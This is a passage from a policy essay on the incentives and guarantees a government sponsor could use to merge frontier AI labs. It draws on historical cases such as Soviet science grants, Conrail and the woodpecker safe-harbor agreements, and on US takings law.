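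The directors proposed the merger to Anthropic during the same days. Ilya Sutskever, the director and chief scientist who later regretted his part in the dismissal, told lawyers that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about it, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The earlier reports said Amodei declined fairly quickly, and both accounts may be true. Either way, the directors offered a merger when they could not deliver the staff who made OpenAI worth merging with.

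The episode shows a weakness in paying staff with shares. OpenAI's employees had a reason to keep the company together, because their shares would lose most of their value if it fell apart. But they believed buyers would pay for the shares only if Altman came back, so the shares led them to defend Altman rather than the board. A sponsor that replaced a popular chief executive could face the same revolt. It would be safer for the sponsor to owe each person part of their retention money as a fixed sum, no matter who runs the lab.

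A fixed sum also helps because researchers care where their colleagues go. Suppose a researcher earns 10 a year at a lab and values working with the present team at another 6. If a rival offers 12, the researcher stays, because staying is worth 16. If the whole team is moving to the rival, staying is worth only 10 and leaving is worth 18, so the lab must add 8 to keep the researcher. Microsoft's promise of a job for everyone made such a collective move possible. A bonus paid only if the whole team stayed would fail when the sponsor needed it, because anyone who expected colleagues to leave would not expect to be paid.

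### A condition that bought silence

A payment that depends on conduct can also suppress warnings. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a share of its future profits. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and its exit papers allowed it to cancel units they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, resigned that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

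After Vox published the terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. The company removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. A commenter on *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety*, a blog post that lists complaints against Altman, thinks this episode reflects worse on him than his manoeuvres against the board, because it targeted his own colleagues.

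The clause was effective because public criticism can't be hidden, just as a lab can't publish its weights in secret. Suppose a former employee holds units worth $2 million and would give up $200,000 to warn the public about a danger. The threat of losing the units is then ten times larger than it needs to be to keep them quiet. Kokotajlo refused anyway, but few people would give up that much.

Staff silence would do more harm inside a merged entity than it did at OpenAI. A worried OpenAI employee could join Anthropic, and journalists could compare the two companies. If there is only one developer, its staff may be the only people who know that something is wrong. The retention terms should therefore list the few acts for which someone would lose the money, such as copying weights out of the building, passing training methods to outsiders or helping to hide a training run. Staff should always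 be free to talk to inspectors and legislators, and to criticise the entity in public as long as they leave out technical details. An independent trustee should decide whether someone has broken the terms, since managers have an interest in treating critics as leakers.

The sponsor should attach conditions only to new money. OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned, and many of them learned of the condition only as they left. A condition can't influence people's conduct before they know about it, and finding out about it late makes the next promise harder to believe.

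### Why researchers change labs

Money motivated many of the moves between labs in 2025 and 2026. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab and raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta later that year, and in January 2026 three members of the founding team returned to OpenAI within days of one another. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a former OpenAI researcher who said the departures had more to do with money than anything else.

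Kahn and Goldman add that young labs have trouble getting enough chips, and that their shares are a riskier form of pay than those of Google, Meta or the established labs. Unclear product plans had also frustrated some Thinking Machines staff. The source was in contact with employees there but is anonymous. OpenAI may simply have wanted to disrupt a rival's fundraising.

Rich companies lose people too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that in 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Several researchers Meta had hired at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI. Researchers told Axios that they also want computing power, influence over what their lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Amodei has reportedly worried that some new recruits come to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

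Researchers can see that a merger would leave fewer labs bidding for them. They may take a rival's offer while rivals still exist, or insist on a contract that fixes their pay for several years after the merger. The civil-service salaries that Schneier and Sanders propose would then be a poor opening offer.

Coercion also drives out a different group of staff. In jhallard's thought experiment, the government has just forced a lab to remove a model's refusals. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers to leave first, because they hold strong convictions, can afford to give up their shares and would see their own work overridden. Each departure would force a reorganisation and put new people in charge of systems they don't understand. The company's value would then fall, driving out the people who joined for the money. The five days at OpenAI in 2023 support the idea that researchers can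 overturn a decision made above them.

Many lab employees are on visas, so the government could try to use their immigration status to make them stay. jhallard thinks tampering with visas might damage the labs even more than seizing their chips.

jhallard also raises a serious counter-argument. Labs are trying to automate their own research, and a lab that depends on 15 executives supervising automated work would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. Governments have long experience of managing executives through board seats, regulation and personal liability. If automation goes that far, a patient government could gain control without losing the staff, because it would no longer need most of them. Nobody knows whether it will. The judgement of the last 50 people might prove impossible to replace, and they would then keep their leverage.

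Some researchers told Axios that they expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of their work, so they want to be paid while they still can. A sponsor should hesitate to treat this as a reason to wait, because a long delay would also leave fewer people inside the labs who could refuse a reckless order or report it.

### Civilian work for weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons scientists still had dangerous knowledge. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) reports from interviews that some scientists earned as little as $7 a month and others went unpaid for long periods. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered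 his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. Weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, and the Center paid them to carry out the ones it approved. The grants were a modest form of conditional payment, because a scientist who left for Iran would lose the money. They also gave scientists work in their own field.

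Deborah Ball, an analyst at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber later tested whether such grants worked. For *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they surveyed just over 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. About 21% said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among the rest. Purely Russian grants made no such difference. Older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while past weapons work made no difference.

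The gap between 12% and 25% probably overstates what the grants achieved. The Center's own programme paid for the survey, and the grants were not random. Foreign funders may have picked scientists who already had Western contacts and so had less interest in North Korea. The finding on Russian grants weakens that objection a little, because it suggests that being good enough to win a grant does not by itself make a scientist loyal. The survey also measured only what people would consider, and many who would consider a move never make one. But it may also understate the risk, because Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the scientists who worried Western governments most.

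Keeping experts in the country did not always stop their knowledge from leaving. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the danger had increasingly shifted from scientists emigrating to foreigners being trained inside the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. An AI researcher who stays could likewise advise a foreign lab in the evenings, so retention terms need to cover outside work as well as resignation.

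Russia's government could also end the arrangement. In August 2010, President Medvedev signed a decree that began the country's withdrawal from the Center. Schweitzer's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* reprints the decree. By then many of the scientists had other work. AI researchers deciding whether to trust a ten-year promise would have to consider how many governments would have to keep it.

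### What one year's pay achieved

Ganguli used a much stronger method to study a simpler programme. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. They did basic research, so most were not weapons experts. Applicants had to have published three papers in recognised journals since 1988. They also had to certify that they intended to spend most of 1993 on their research, but nobody checked whether they did.

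The publication rule let Ganguli compare people with almost identical records. A physicist who published two papers in 1992 and one in 1988 would have qualified, for example, while one who published two in 1992 and one in 1987 would not. Such pairs should differ mainly in whether they could get the money. Scientists just inside the rule were only 15 percentage points more likely to receive the grant, because many who qualified never applied. They also published about 0.4 more papers each between 1994 and 1997. Dividing 0.4 by 0.15 gives a rough effect of 2.6 papers for each scientist who received a grant because of the rule.

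Ganguli's fuller calculation finds a gain of 1.9 papers over those four years, when similar scientists who just missed qualifying published 1.7. It also finds that the share still publishing between 1998 and 2002 rose by about 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%. Dividing by 0.15 multiplies any error almost sevenfold, so these figures could be well off. A more cautious comparison, which counts everyone who qualified whether or not they applied, finds about 20% more papers a year. The peer-reviewed version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), reports the same main results.

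In Moscow, where living costs were higher and there were more jobs outside science, the money had no detectable effect on whether scientists stayed in research. But it reduced emigration by about 32 percentage points among Moscow scientists who kept publishing. A second grant of $1,000, which leading scientists divided among their teams, raised the leaders' output but seems to have made emigration easier for them.

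Ball and Gerber asked about the behaviour that worried governments but could not show that grants caused the difference. Ganguli could show that grants had an effect, but only on whether ordinary scientists kept doing research. Together, the studies make it plausible that modest pay keeps experts who have lost their income and would rather stay in their field.

The grants Ganguli studied worked without an enforceable condition. They let people afford to do what they already wanted to do, so in the terms used for labs, they met the participation condition but did little to meet the incentive condition. Top AI researchers resemble the Moscow scientists but have even more alternatives, and they don't need help to afford a career in research.

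### What to offer AI researchers

Money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. Economists often assume that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. On that assumption, a $5 million bonus is worth about 37 times as much to someone with $1 million as to someone with $100 million. To give the richer person the same incentive, the sponsor would have to pay about $500 million. That would be absurd for most staff, though Meta has reportedly made offers on this scale.

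Cash is still a good way to keep the many engineers and newer researchers who are not yet rich. Paying 1,000 people an extra $2 million a year would cost $2 billion, or 0.2% of the value of a lab worth $1 trillion. The payments should start when the sponsor announces the merger and continue in yearly instalments after it closes, for as long as the person stays. California's rules allow paying people to stay, though they make it hard to punish those who leave. An independent trustee should owe each person a fixed amount, so that the payments survive a change of chief executive and don't shrink when colleagues resign. Shares in the merged entity can supplement the cash, but they lose value in a crisis, when the sponsor most needs people to stay.

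The sponsor can offer the most senior researchers better incentives than cash. The merged entity would hold most of the country's advanced chips, and it could promise in writing to reserve some for projects that researchers choose. It could keep existing teams together under their own leaders. It could also offer foreign staff and their families secure immigration status, which costs a government very little and which no rival employer can match.

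A guaranteed job is not enough to keep safety researchers if their work changes. Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, until the company dissolved the team in late 2024. OpenAI let its members look for other posts in the company, but Campbell testified that she saw no opening to do the work she cared about, and she left. A sponsor that wants to keep its safety researchers has to protect the safety programme by giving it its own budget and a leader whom the chief executive cannot dismiss alone.

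Some people will refuse to work for a merged entity on any terms, and the sponsor should plan for them. It could offer them paid posts with the independent evaluators who check the labs, or with outside institutes that study models under secure conditions. They would keep working in their field without strengthening a rival, much as the Center gave weapons scientists civilian projects. They could also help the evaluators because they know where a lab might hide a training run. The evaluators would have to pay well enough to compete with Meta, so in practice the sponsor must fund these posts from the same budget as the retention payments.

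## Guarantees for those already in place: Conrail's workers and American woodland owners

Retention pay gives researchers a reason to stay once a merger is under way. Before that, the sponsor needs people not to fight the merger or rush to get ahead of it, and they are likely to do both if they expect to lose what they already have. Grandfathering reduces that fear by letting them keep some of what they have. In one law, Congress promised railway workers so much that the money ran out in under four years. In another, it promised nothing to landowners with endangered species, and some of them cut down the trees that the species needed.

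### Conrail's promise to its workers

In the early 1970s several large railways in the north-eastern and midwestern United States were bankrupt. Under the Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973, Congress merged them into one company, Conrail, which started running trains in April 1976. A merged railway can run with fewer staff, so the Act also protected workers' incomes. Workers with at least five years' service when the Act took effect were protected until the age of 65. If the merger cut their pay, they received a monthly allowance to make up for it. They lost the protection if they resigned or the company fired them, so the guarantee also gave them a reason to stay.

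Congress set aside $250 million for these payments. *Employee Protection Provisions of the Rail Act Need Change* (1979), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, gave estimates of the eventual cost ranging from $884 million to $1.7 billion and warned that none was reliable. By February 1980 the fund was empty, but the law required employers to keep paying.

The original budget misjudged how workers would use the guarantee. According to GAO's *Proposed Amendments to Title V of the Regional Rail Reorganization Act* (1980), Congress had heard that most of the money would go on one-off payments to people who left, but monthly allowances took most of it. Comparable federal schemes stopped after six years, whereas a Conrail worker aged 35 could claim for 30 years. GAO's *Conrail Faces Continuing Problems* (1978) noted that the company knew the fund would need more money but had put nothing in its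 business plan to cover it.

The Act also left room for disagreement about which losses it covered, and each of the nine employers handing out the money interpreted it for itself. Conrail negotiated smaller train crews and used the fund to pay workers who gave up their jobs as a result. GAO objected that the merger had not caused those departures. The payments were within the letter of the law, but GAO thought Congress had meant to help only people harmed by the merger.

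An AI merger would make this dispute harder to resolve, because the labs are automating their own research. If the merged entity no longer needs an engineer, the cause might be a duplicate team from another lab or a model that now does the work. A guarantee that doesn't specify which of these it covers could require compensating every worker AI replaces.

In 1980 the U.S. Congress amended the monthly allowance and the rules on how long it lasted, and in 1981 it replaced the whole system. Congress's reasons, recorded in the U.S. Code, were that benefits had far exceeded what anyone had expected and that making Conrail pay them would have destroyed its chance of becoming profitable. Under the new law, Conrail could end a worker's employment by paying $350 for each month of service, up to $25,000 (U.S. Code (1998)). Workers reached that limit after about six years, so those with 30 years' service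 got no more. The remaining federal protection ended when the government sold Conrail in April 1987, though the company still owed its staff what it had agreed with their representatives in 1985.

A worker who was 35 in 1976 therefore had a promise that ran until 2006, and Congress withdrew it after five years. No one can know how much opposition to the merger the promise prevented in the meantime. But AI researchers would be right to doubt a similar promise that ran for decades. A smaller promise with the money already in a trust would be worth more to them.

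The railways' creditors received Conrail shares, along with government-backed certificates that would make up the difference if the shares were worth less than a set minimum. The government and the creditors spent years arguing about what the old railways had been worth. Penn Central, the largest of the railways, settled for about $2.1 billion at the end of 1980. A similar guarantee would make shares in a merged AI entity more attractive to cautious owners, but the public would bear the loss if the entity did badly, and the government and the owners would still have to agree on a price for each lab.

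Conrail did not guarantee the top job to anyone from the bankrupt railways. It went to Edward Jordan, who had run the federal agency that planned the merger, and he held it until the end of 1980. His successor, Stanley Crane, came from the profitable Southern Railway. The sponsor protected the workforce's pay and still chose its own chief executive, which was easier because the old managers had presided over bankruptcies. It would probably be harder with the AI labs, whose heads have been very successful and might take staff with them if they left.

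### Cutting the trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm an endangered animal, and courts and officials have interpreted harm to include damaging its habitat. The restriction applies only if the animal lives on the land. If a forest would suit an endangered bird but has none yet, its owner can legally cut it down to keep the bird from ever coming.

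The red-cockaded woodpecker gave owners in the south-eastern United States a strong reason to do this. It nests in living pines, usually more than 70 years old, and a single family group needs between 60 and 200 acres. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, cite estimates that each group cost the landowner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber sales, for which the government paid no compensation.

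They describe the owner's choice with a short model. Cutting early costs the owner C, because the trees have not reached their best value. Waiting risks a loss L if woodpeckers move in and the government restricts logging, which happens with probability p. Cutting early pays when

pL > C.

Suppose the trees will be worth 100 at full growth but only 20 under restrictions, a loss L of 80, and cutting early costs 10. The owner should cut early if p, the chance of restrictions, is above 12.5%. Since p is the chance that woodpeckers arrive multiplied by the chance that the government finds them, better detection makes owners more likely to cut early, whereas it makes a lab less likely to train in secret after a merger. But if a sponsor announces strict inspections for next year, labs have more reason to finish a dangerous training run this year.

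Lueck and Michael tested the model with a government survey that recorded 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners had cut 385 of the plots in between. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker groups within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, and controlled for the age, value and species of the trees, site quality and type of owner. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut during the period if there were no woodpeckers within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171 groups, which was typical of the area where the birds were most common. Owners in that area also cut their trees about three years younger than owners with only a few groups nearby did.

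The average drop of three years probably reflects large changes by a few owners. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner, made a similar change. After the government restricted logging on 1,500 of his 7,200 acres to protect 12 groups of the birds, he began cutting his remaining forest at 40 years instead of 80. He dropped a lawsuit in 1996 under a settlement in which he paid about $40,000 to move the birds to a national forest.

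Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of suitable forest in six years, enough to support 25 to 76 woodpecker groups under ideal conditions. About 84 groups lived on private land in the main woodpecker area in the early 1980s, so the loss was large for the species, even though most owners did nothing unusual. However, the effect was not statistically significant when they counted only birds within five miles, perhaps because restrictions already kept some owners that close from cutting. Lueck and Michael also could not tell whether the Act destroyed more habitat than it saved.

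Landowners react fastest when they see new rules coming. In 1999 North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, and within a few months landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much as in a normal year. In 2006 federal officials told the town of Boiling Spring Lakes that they were mapping woodpecker habitat. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) reports that owners immediately applied for permits to clear their land, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss* reports that the town issued 368 tree-cutting permits within months. The labs would also see a standstill coming, and they already own the chips to rush a training run before it began.

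### Safe harbor agreements

In the early 1990s, officials, conservation groups and woodpecker experts looked for a way to remove the owners' fear. They thought most owners were willing to help the birds but would not accept the liability (Environmental Defense Fund, 2005). The government introduced their solution, the safe harbor agreement, in the Sandhills region of North Carolina in 1995. An owner agrees to look after the woodpeckers already on the land and to manage the forest in ways that help them. In return, the government promises never to require the owner to protect more groups than the baseline, the number living there at the start. If an owner enrols with two groups and later has five, the owner may cut the trees that the extra three use.

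In the model, the agreement reduces L to zero for birds that arrive later, so the owner no longer gains by cutting early. The government loses very little, since it gives up only restrictions tied to birds that might never have come.

U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015) counted more than 400 enrolled owners in nine states, with almost 2.5 million acres and 160 woodpecker groups above the baseline. Only a couple of owners had used their right to remove the extra birds. By 2024 the Interior Department put enrolment at 459 owners. The guarantee also survived a change in the law that year, when the government moved the woodpecker from "endangered" to the less serious "threatened" category. Tall Timbers' *Downlisting the Red-cockaded Woodpecker* confirms that existing agreements stay as they were.

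Owners who never meant to cut had the least to lose by joining, so enrolment alone does not prove that owners behaved differently. *Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act* (2019) compares enrolled land with similar land outside the programme and finds 7 to 13 percentage points less logging on the enrolled land. The true effect may be smaller, because matching on recorded characteristics can't fully account for an owner's attitude.

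In *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft working paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) used a survey of 530 owners covering 1993 to 1997 to estimate that having many woodpeckers nearby brought logging forward by about 0.7 years. Their equivalent estimate for the 1980s was two years. Safe harbor agreements began in the middle of the later period, but the government had also started enforcing the Act more flexibly, and the later survey had less information about the trees. The drop is consistent with owners rushing less once they felt safer, but it doesn't show which change reassured them.

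The effect on the birds is clearer but modest. Smith, Brust and colleagues (2018), in *How effective is the Safe Harbor program*, followed 55 woodpecker territories in the Sandhills from 1980 to 2014, 30 of them on enrolled land. In the 19 years after the programme began, the estimated chance that woodpeckers had abandoned a territory rose from 6% to 20% on unenrolled land and stayed close to zero on enrolled land. More of the enrolled territories had received artificial nest holes, which may explain the difference. Most measures of breeding success did not improve.

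### Who pays for having held back

Safe harbor agreements remove landowners' reason to cut in future, but they leave an owner who kept old trees worse off than one who cut them. A sponsor of an AI merger should avoid this flaw. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Red-cockaded Woodpecker Safe Harbor Program* sets the baseline at the number of breeding groups on the land when the owner enrols. Suppose two neighbours each had forest suitable for five groups. One cut everything in 1990 and enrols with a baseline of zero. The other kept the old trees, has five groups and must protect them. Based on cost estimates for the 1980s, protecting them would cost between $150,000 and $1 million.

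A standstill could do the same to a careful lab. Anthropic has delayed training its next model until at least January 2027. If a standstill began on 1 January and let every lab keep using the models it had already trained, Anthropic would have only its older model, while any rival that had not paused would keep its newer one. After seeing this happen once, no lab would pause voluntarily while a standstill was under discussion.

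A past valuation date, like the one Britain used in the 1970s, would protect Anthropic's share of the merged entity but not the sales it would lose during the freeze. The sponsor could pay for those lost sales if the lab had recorded the delay before the sponsor announced the standstill. Otherwise any lab could claim it had been about to train something better. Anthropic's share prospectus, which mentioned the delay in October, would count as such a record. The sponsor should compensate such a lab with money, not by letting it train another dangerous model.

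The baseline idea is still useful for voluntary safety measures. A lab that lets in outside evaluators, or waits longer before using its new models, may fear that legislators will make the measure a permanent duty for that lab alone. The sponsor could promise to judge each lab only against the common legal minimum, however much more it does. As with the landowners, most labs might never go back to the minimum. The promise should not cover publishing weights, because a lab that went back to the minimum there could do damage that nobody can undo, whereas a landowner who cuts the trees of three extra woodpecker groups leaves the species no worse off than before the agreement.

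### A guarantee for staff and leaders

Conrail's experience suggests keeping the staff guarantee separate from retention pay. Retention pay should go to the people the merged entity needs, while the guarantee reassures those who fear they won't be needed, such as staff on one of two teams that build the same product. The guarantee should cover people the labs employed on a date before the announcement, at their pay on that date. If it covered everyone employed on the day of the merger, a lab could hire freely and raise salaries beforehand at the sponsor's expense.

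The cost of a pay guarantee depends mostly on how long it lasts. If the merger moves 1,000 people into jobs that pay $500,000 a year less, making up the difference costs $500 million a year, or $1.5 billion over three years. If the guarantee ran to age 65 and the average recipient was 35, it would cost $15 billion. The sponsor could deposit $1.5 billion with a trustee on the day of the announcement. Congress would probably not set aside $15 billion in advance, and staff who knew what happened at Conrail would not rely on Congress to keep paying every year.

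Staff would lose the guarantee on the same short list of grounds as retention pay, and the same independent trustee would decide. Dismissal by managers should not be enough to end it, as it was at Conrail, because a manager could then save money by firing people.

A leader's guarantee would cover a post as well as an income. A founder who expects to lose control on the day of the merger has a strong reason to delay it, and has more power than anyone else to speed up training in the meantime. A promised three-year post would give the founder something to lose by defecting. But like yearly payments for keeping weights private, it would deter less as the term ran out, and in the last month a leader would have almost nothing to lose. The sponsor can prevent this by holding back a payment until a year or two after the term ends.

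### Leaving the racers in charge

Critics could fairly object that such a guarantee would leave the people who ran the race in charge of the merged entity. RCA inherited American Marconi's managers and their habits, and within a year the Navy was complaining that they wanted a monopoly. AI leaders would have no competitors left to restrain them. If everyone expects the head of the most advanced lab to get the top post, the post also becomes another reason to race, and some founders may want it more than money.

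Leaders have useful knowledge, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 after the board removed a popular chief executive. These are good reasons not to dismiss the founders at once, but they don't justify letting them decide how fast to train and what to release. Conrail protected its workers under an outside chief executive, which shows that a sponsor can protect staff without leaving the existing leaders in control. However, Conrail's workers had no other railway offering to hire them all, as Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff.

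A fixed term only partly resolves the objection. If the labs soon automate their research, the most dangerous decisions may come in the first three years, while the guarantee is in force. A leader could also use those years to appoint allies and control what the reviewers find out, becoming hard to replace by the time the term ends.

The sponsor should therefore guarantee the leaders' income and their role in running their own teams, but from the first day give a separate board the decisions about large training runs, access to weights and release. This would make the offer less attractive to founders who care most about control, and some may refuse any role with less authority than they have now, as Amodei's rejection of a merger in 2023 suggests. To persuade them, the sponsor would have to rely on other pressure, such as priority access to chips for the labs that join.

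Leaders' terms should also end automatically, with the posts open to outside candidates, so that a founder who wants to continue has to persuade a review panel that no lab leader appointed. If leaders stayed on unless someone removed them, most would probably stay, just as defence agencies renew nearly all secrecy orders.

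## Putting the terms together: one scheme worked through

The following scheme for three labs illustrates one of the many ways a sponsor could combine these terms. No government or lab has proposed it, and its amounts are in invented units of money.

Lab A has recently pulled ahead and would be worth 115 if it stayed independent. Labs B and C would be worth 90 each. Over the past six months, while the lead changed hands, each lab was worth about 100 on average. The sponsor starts from that average, adds a fifth to persuade the labs to join, and offers each lab 120. Each lab receives 80 of this unconditionally and the other 40 only if it complies with the terms.

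Paying all three labs the same removes any reward for being in front, but the sponsor pays 360 for labs worth 295. Almost all of the extra 65 goes to B and C, which would have joined for less. A gains only 5 by joining, so small changes in the terms can make it refuse.

### The order of events

The sponsor first chooses a past valuation period in private, because it needs the period to set the amounts in the offers. Officials, lawyers and accountants will know the choice, and one of them may leak it or trade on it, so the offers should go out within days.

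The sponsor sends all three offers on the same morning, and none takes effect unless every lab signs. If it approached the labs one at a time, the last could hold out for more, and the earlier ones would have weeks to start a training run before the freeze.

The standstill on large training runs and weight publication begins when the offers arrive. Starting it earlier would reveal the merger, and starting it only at signing would let the labs rush to train or publish while they decided. The sponsor could withdraw the offer from any lab that breaks the freeze, but that would hardly restrain A, which would lose only the 5 it gains by joining if it broke the freeze before signing, compared with 40 afterwards. The sponsor therefore needs either a very short signing period or a general power to freeze training, granted by Congress beforehand. The law granting that power could also settle the antitrust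 question. Labs would take the law as a hint that a merger was coming, but they would not know the date.

Closing comes months after signing, once the merged entity has secure data centres and its own management. At closing, the sponsor should take custody of the weights before paying each lab its 80, because the 80 stops being an incentive to cooperate once the lab has it. A neutral agent could hold the money until inspectors have confirmed the transfer and watched the labs delete their other copies. Nobody can prove that no copy remains, which is one reason to keep 40 at risk afterwards.

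The conditional payments are due 6, 12, 18 and 24 months after closing. If the sponsor counted from signing instead, a lab could collect part of the money while it delayed the handover. The guarantees for staff and leaders end last, at month 36. The lab's old staff are the people most likely to know whether a former owner kept a copy of the weights or is training a model elsewhere, so their pay should still be protected when the sponsor decides on the owners' last payment.

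### When to pay the 40

The basic schedule has four payments of 10 each. A former owner who breaks the terms loses any payments the sponsor hasn't yet made. After closing, the main ways to break the terms are to publish a hidden copy of the weights, which everyone would notice, or to finance a secret training run, which inspectors might have a 50% chance of finding.

| Months after closing | Still unpaid | Largest gain from publishing that it deters | Largest gain from secret training that it deters |
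|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 6 to 12 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 12 to 18 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 18 to 24 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| After 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deterrent shrinks as the sponsor pays its bill. An owner who could gain 25 by publishing a hidden copy would keep quiet for a year, then publish once it had only 20 left to lose.

The shrinking unpaid amount matters less if the gain from defecting shrinks too. If publishing is worth 40 at closing and its value halves every six months, the gain falls to 20, 10 and 5, which is always less than the unpaid amount, so the schedule works until month 24. The gain from secret training does not fade, and may grow as chips get cheaper. Inspectors may also find a breach late. If an owner finances a secret run in month 11 and inspectors find it in month 13, the sponsor has already paid out half the money.

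Paying the whole 40 at month 24 solves both problems, because the full amount stays at risk for two years. But owners value later money less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the four payments are worth about 35.6 at closing, while the single late payment is worth 33.1. With the 80, A would receive 115.6 under the first schedule and 113.1 under the second, so switching to the late payment would be enough to make it refuse. The sponsor could raise the payment to about 43, or pay interest on it. A single late payment also requires more trust, because the labs would not have the evidence that an on-time payment at month 6 gives them that the sponsor will pay again.

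The sponsor could instead pay the 40 in shares of the merged entity that owners cannot sell for two years and forfeit if they break the terms. If an owner's secret training lowered the entity's value by a quarter, the owner would lose all 40 if inspectors found out and 10 if they didn't. If detection is as likely as not, the expected loss is 25, compared with 20 for cash paid at the end. But if the shares halved in value for other reasons, the expected loss would halve too, and the advantage over cash would disappear. A might also value the shares at less than the sponsor does. If it thought they were worth 30, the whole offer would be worth 110 to it and it would stay out. The terms would also have to stop owners from borrowing against the shares or betting on a fall in their price, because either would let them pass the risk to someone else.

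A single cash payment at the end, with interest, therefore looks like the best use of the 40, provided the labs trust the sponsor to pay and the sponsor can legally withhold the money.

### Can the government withhold what it owes?

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Justia's *Just Compensation*, a legal reference page, explains that the owner must receive "a full and perfect equivalent", normally the price a willing buyer would pay. Patents and trade secrets count as property, so a lab's weights and training methods probably would too.

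If Congress merged the labs by force, the sponsor's private valuation period could be the first term to fail. The Supreme Court has required a way to adjust an award when a long time passes between valuation and payment, so A could probably claim its current 115 instead of the six-month average of 100. In the sponsor's favor, the government need not pay for value it has created itself, which might exclude a rise in A's price caused by the merger plan, and courts leave an owner's speculative schemes out of the valuation.

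The sponsor would have even more trouble withholding money. No Supreme Court ruling covers a lab that publishes its weights after a merger, but the argument would probably follow *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), a tax case. A woman owed about $15,000 in property taxes, interest and penalties on her flat, and the county sold it for $40,000 and kept all the money. The Court held unanimously that the county could collect the debt but could not use it to take more than she owed. By analogy, if the sponsor owed a lab 100 and the lab's breach caused proven damage of 25, the sponsor might deduct 25 but would still have to pay 75.

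A ruling from June 2026 gives governments a little more room in setting compensation. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That Delinquent Taxpayers Are Not Entitled to Recover* (2026) describes a Michigan house that the authorities assessed at $194,400 and sold for $76,008 over a tax debt of about $2,242. If the sale was fair, the owner's family could claim only what was left of the sale price after the debt, not the market value. Inverse Condemnation's *Pung decided just compensation may not always mean fair market value* (2026) quotes the court's reminder that judges have used other standards when market value was too hard to determine. That could help a sponsor value a lab with no share price. The ruling does much less to justify withholding money, because the court relied on the long history of tax sales and on the fact that owners can usually avoid a sale by paying their taxes.

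A government need not compensate owners for property it lawfully acquires through a power other than compulsory purchase, such as the forfeiture of a car used in a crime. Congress could try to use this exception by making it an offence to publish weights and having offenders forfeit their compensation. But a forfeiture meant partly to punish counts as a fine, and the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. Strader's *Taking the Wind out of the Government's Sails?* describes how the Supreme Court used this limit and the right to due process to severely restrict forfeitures.

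So in a compulsory merger, a sponsor could safely make only the premium above market value conditional. That premium is 5 for A and 30 each for B and C. To keep 40 at risk for every lab, the sponsor would have to offer 155 to A and 130 each to B and C, a total of 415 instead of 360. Separate fines for publishing weights would replace some of that money more cheaply, as long as courts did not find them excessive.

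A merger by agreement avoids most of this. If an owner and the government agree on a price by contract, the Takings Clause does not apply to that price, and an owner who did not ask for interest on a late payment cannot claim it afterwards. A lab that signs freely can therefore agree to make a third of its price depend on its conduct.

A court may ask how free the choice was, and two cases point in opposite directions. In the Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it without payment, arguing that they had chosen to enter the raisin market. The court rejected this argument because selling raisins is an ordinary activity, not a favour the government can trade for constitutional rights. In a 1984 case, pesticide makers had to disclose trade secrets to get a licence, and the court treated this as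 a voluntary exchange because permission to sell a dangerous chemical was a valuable benefit. A sponsor would liken frontier models to pesticides, while a lab would compare itself to the raisin growers.

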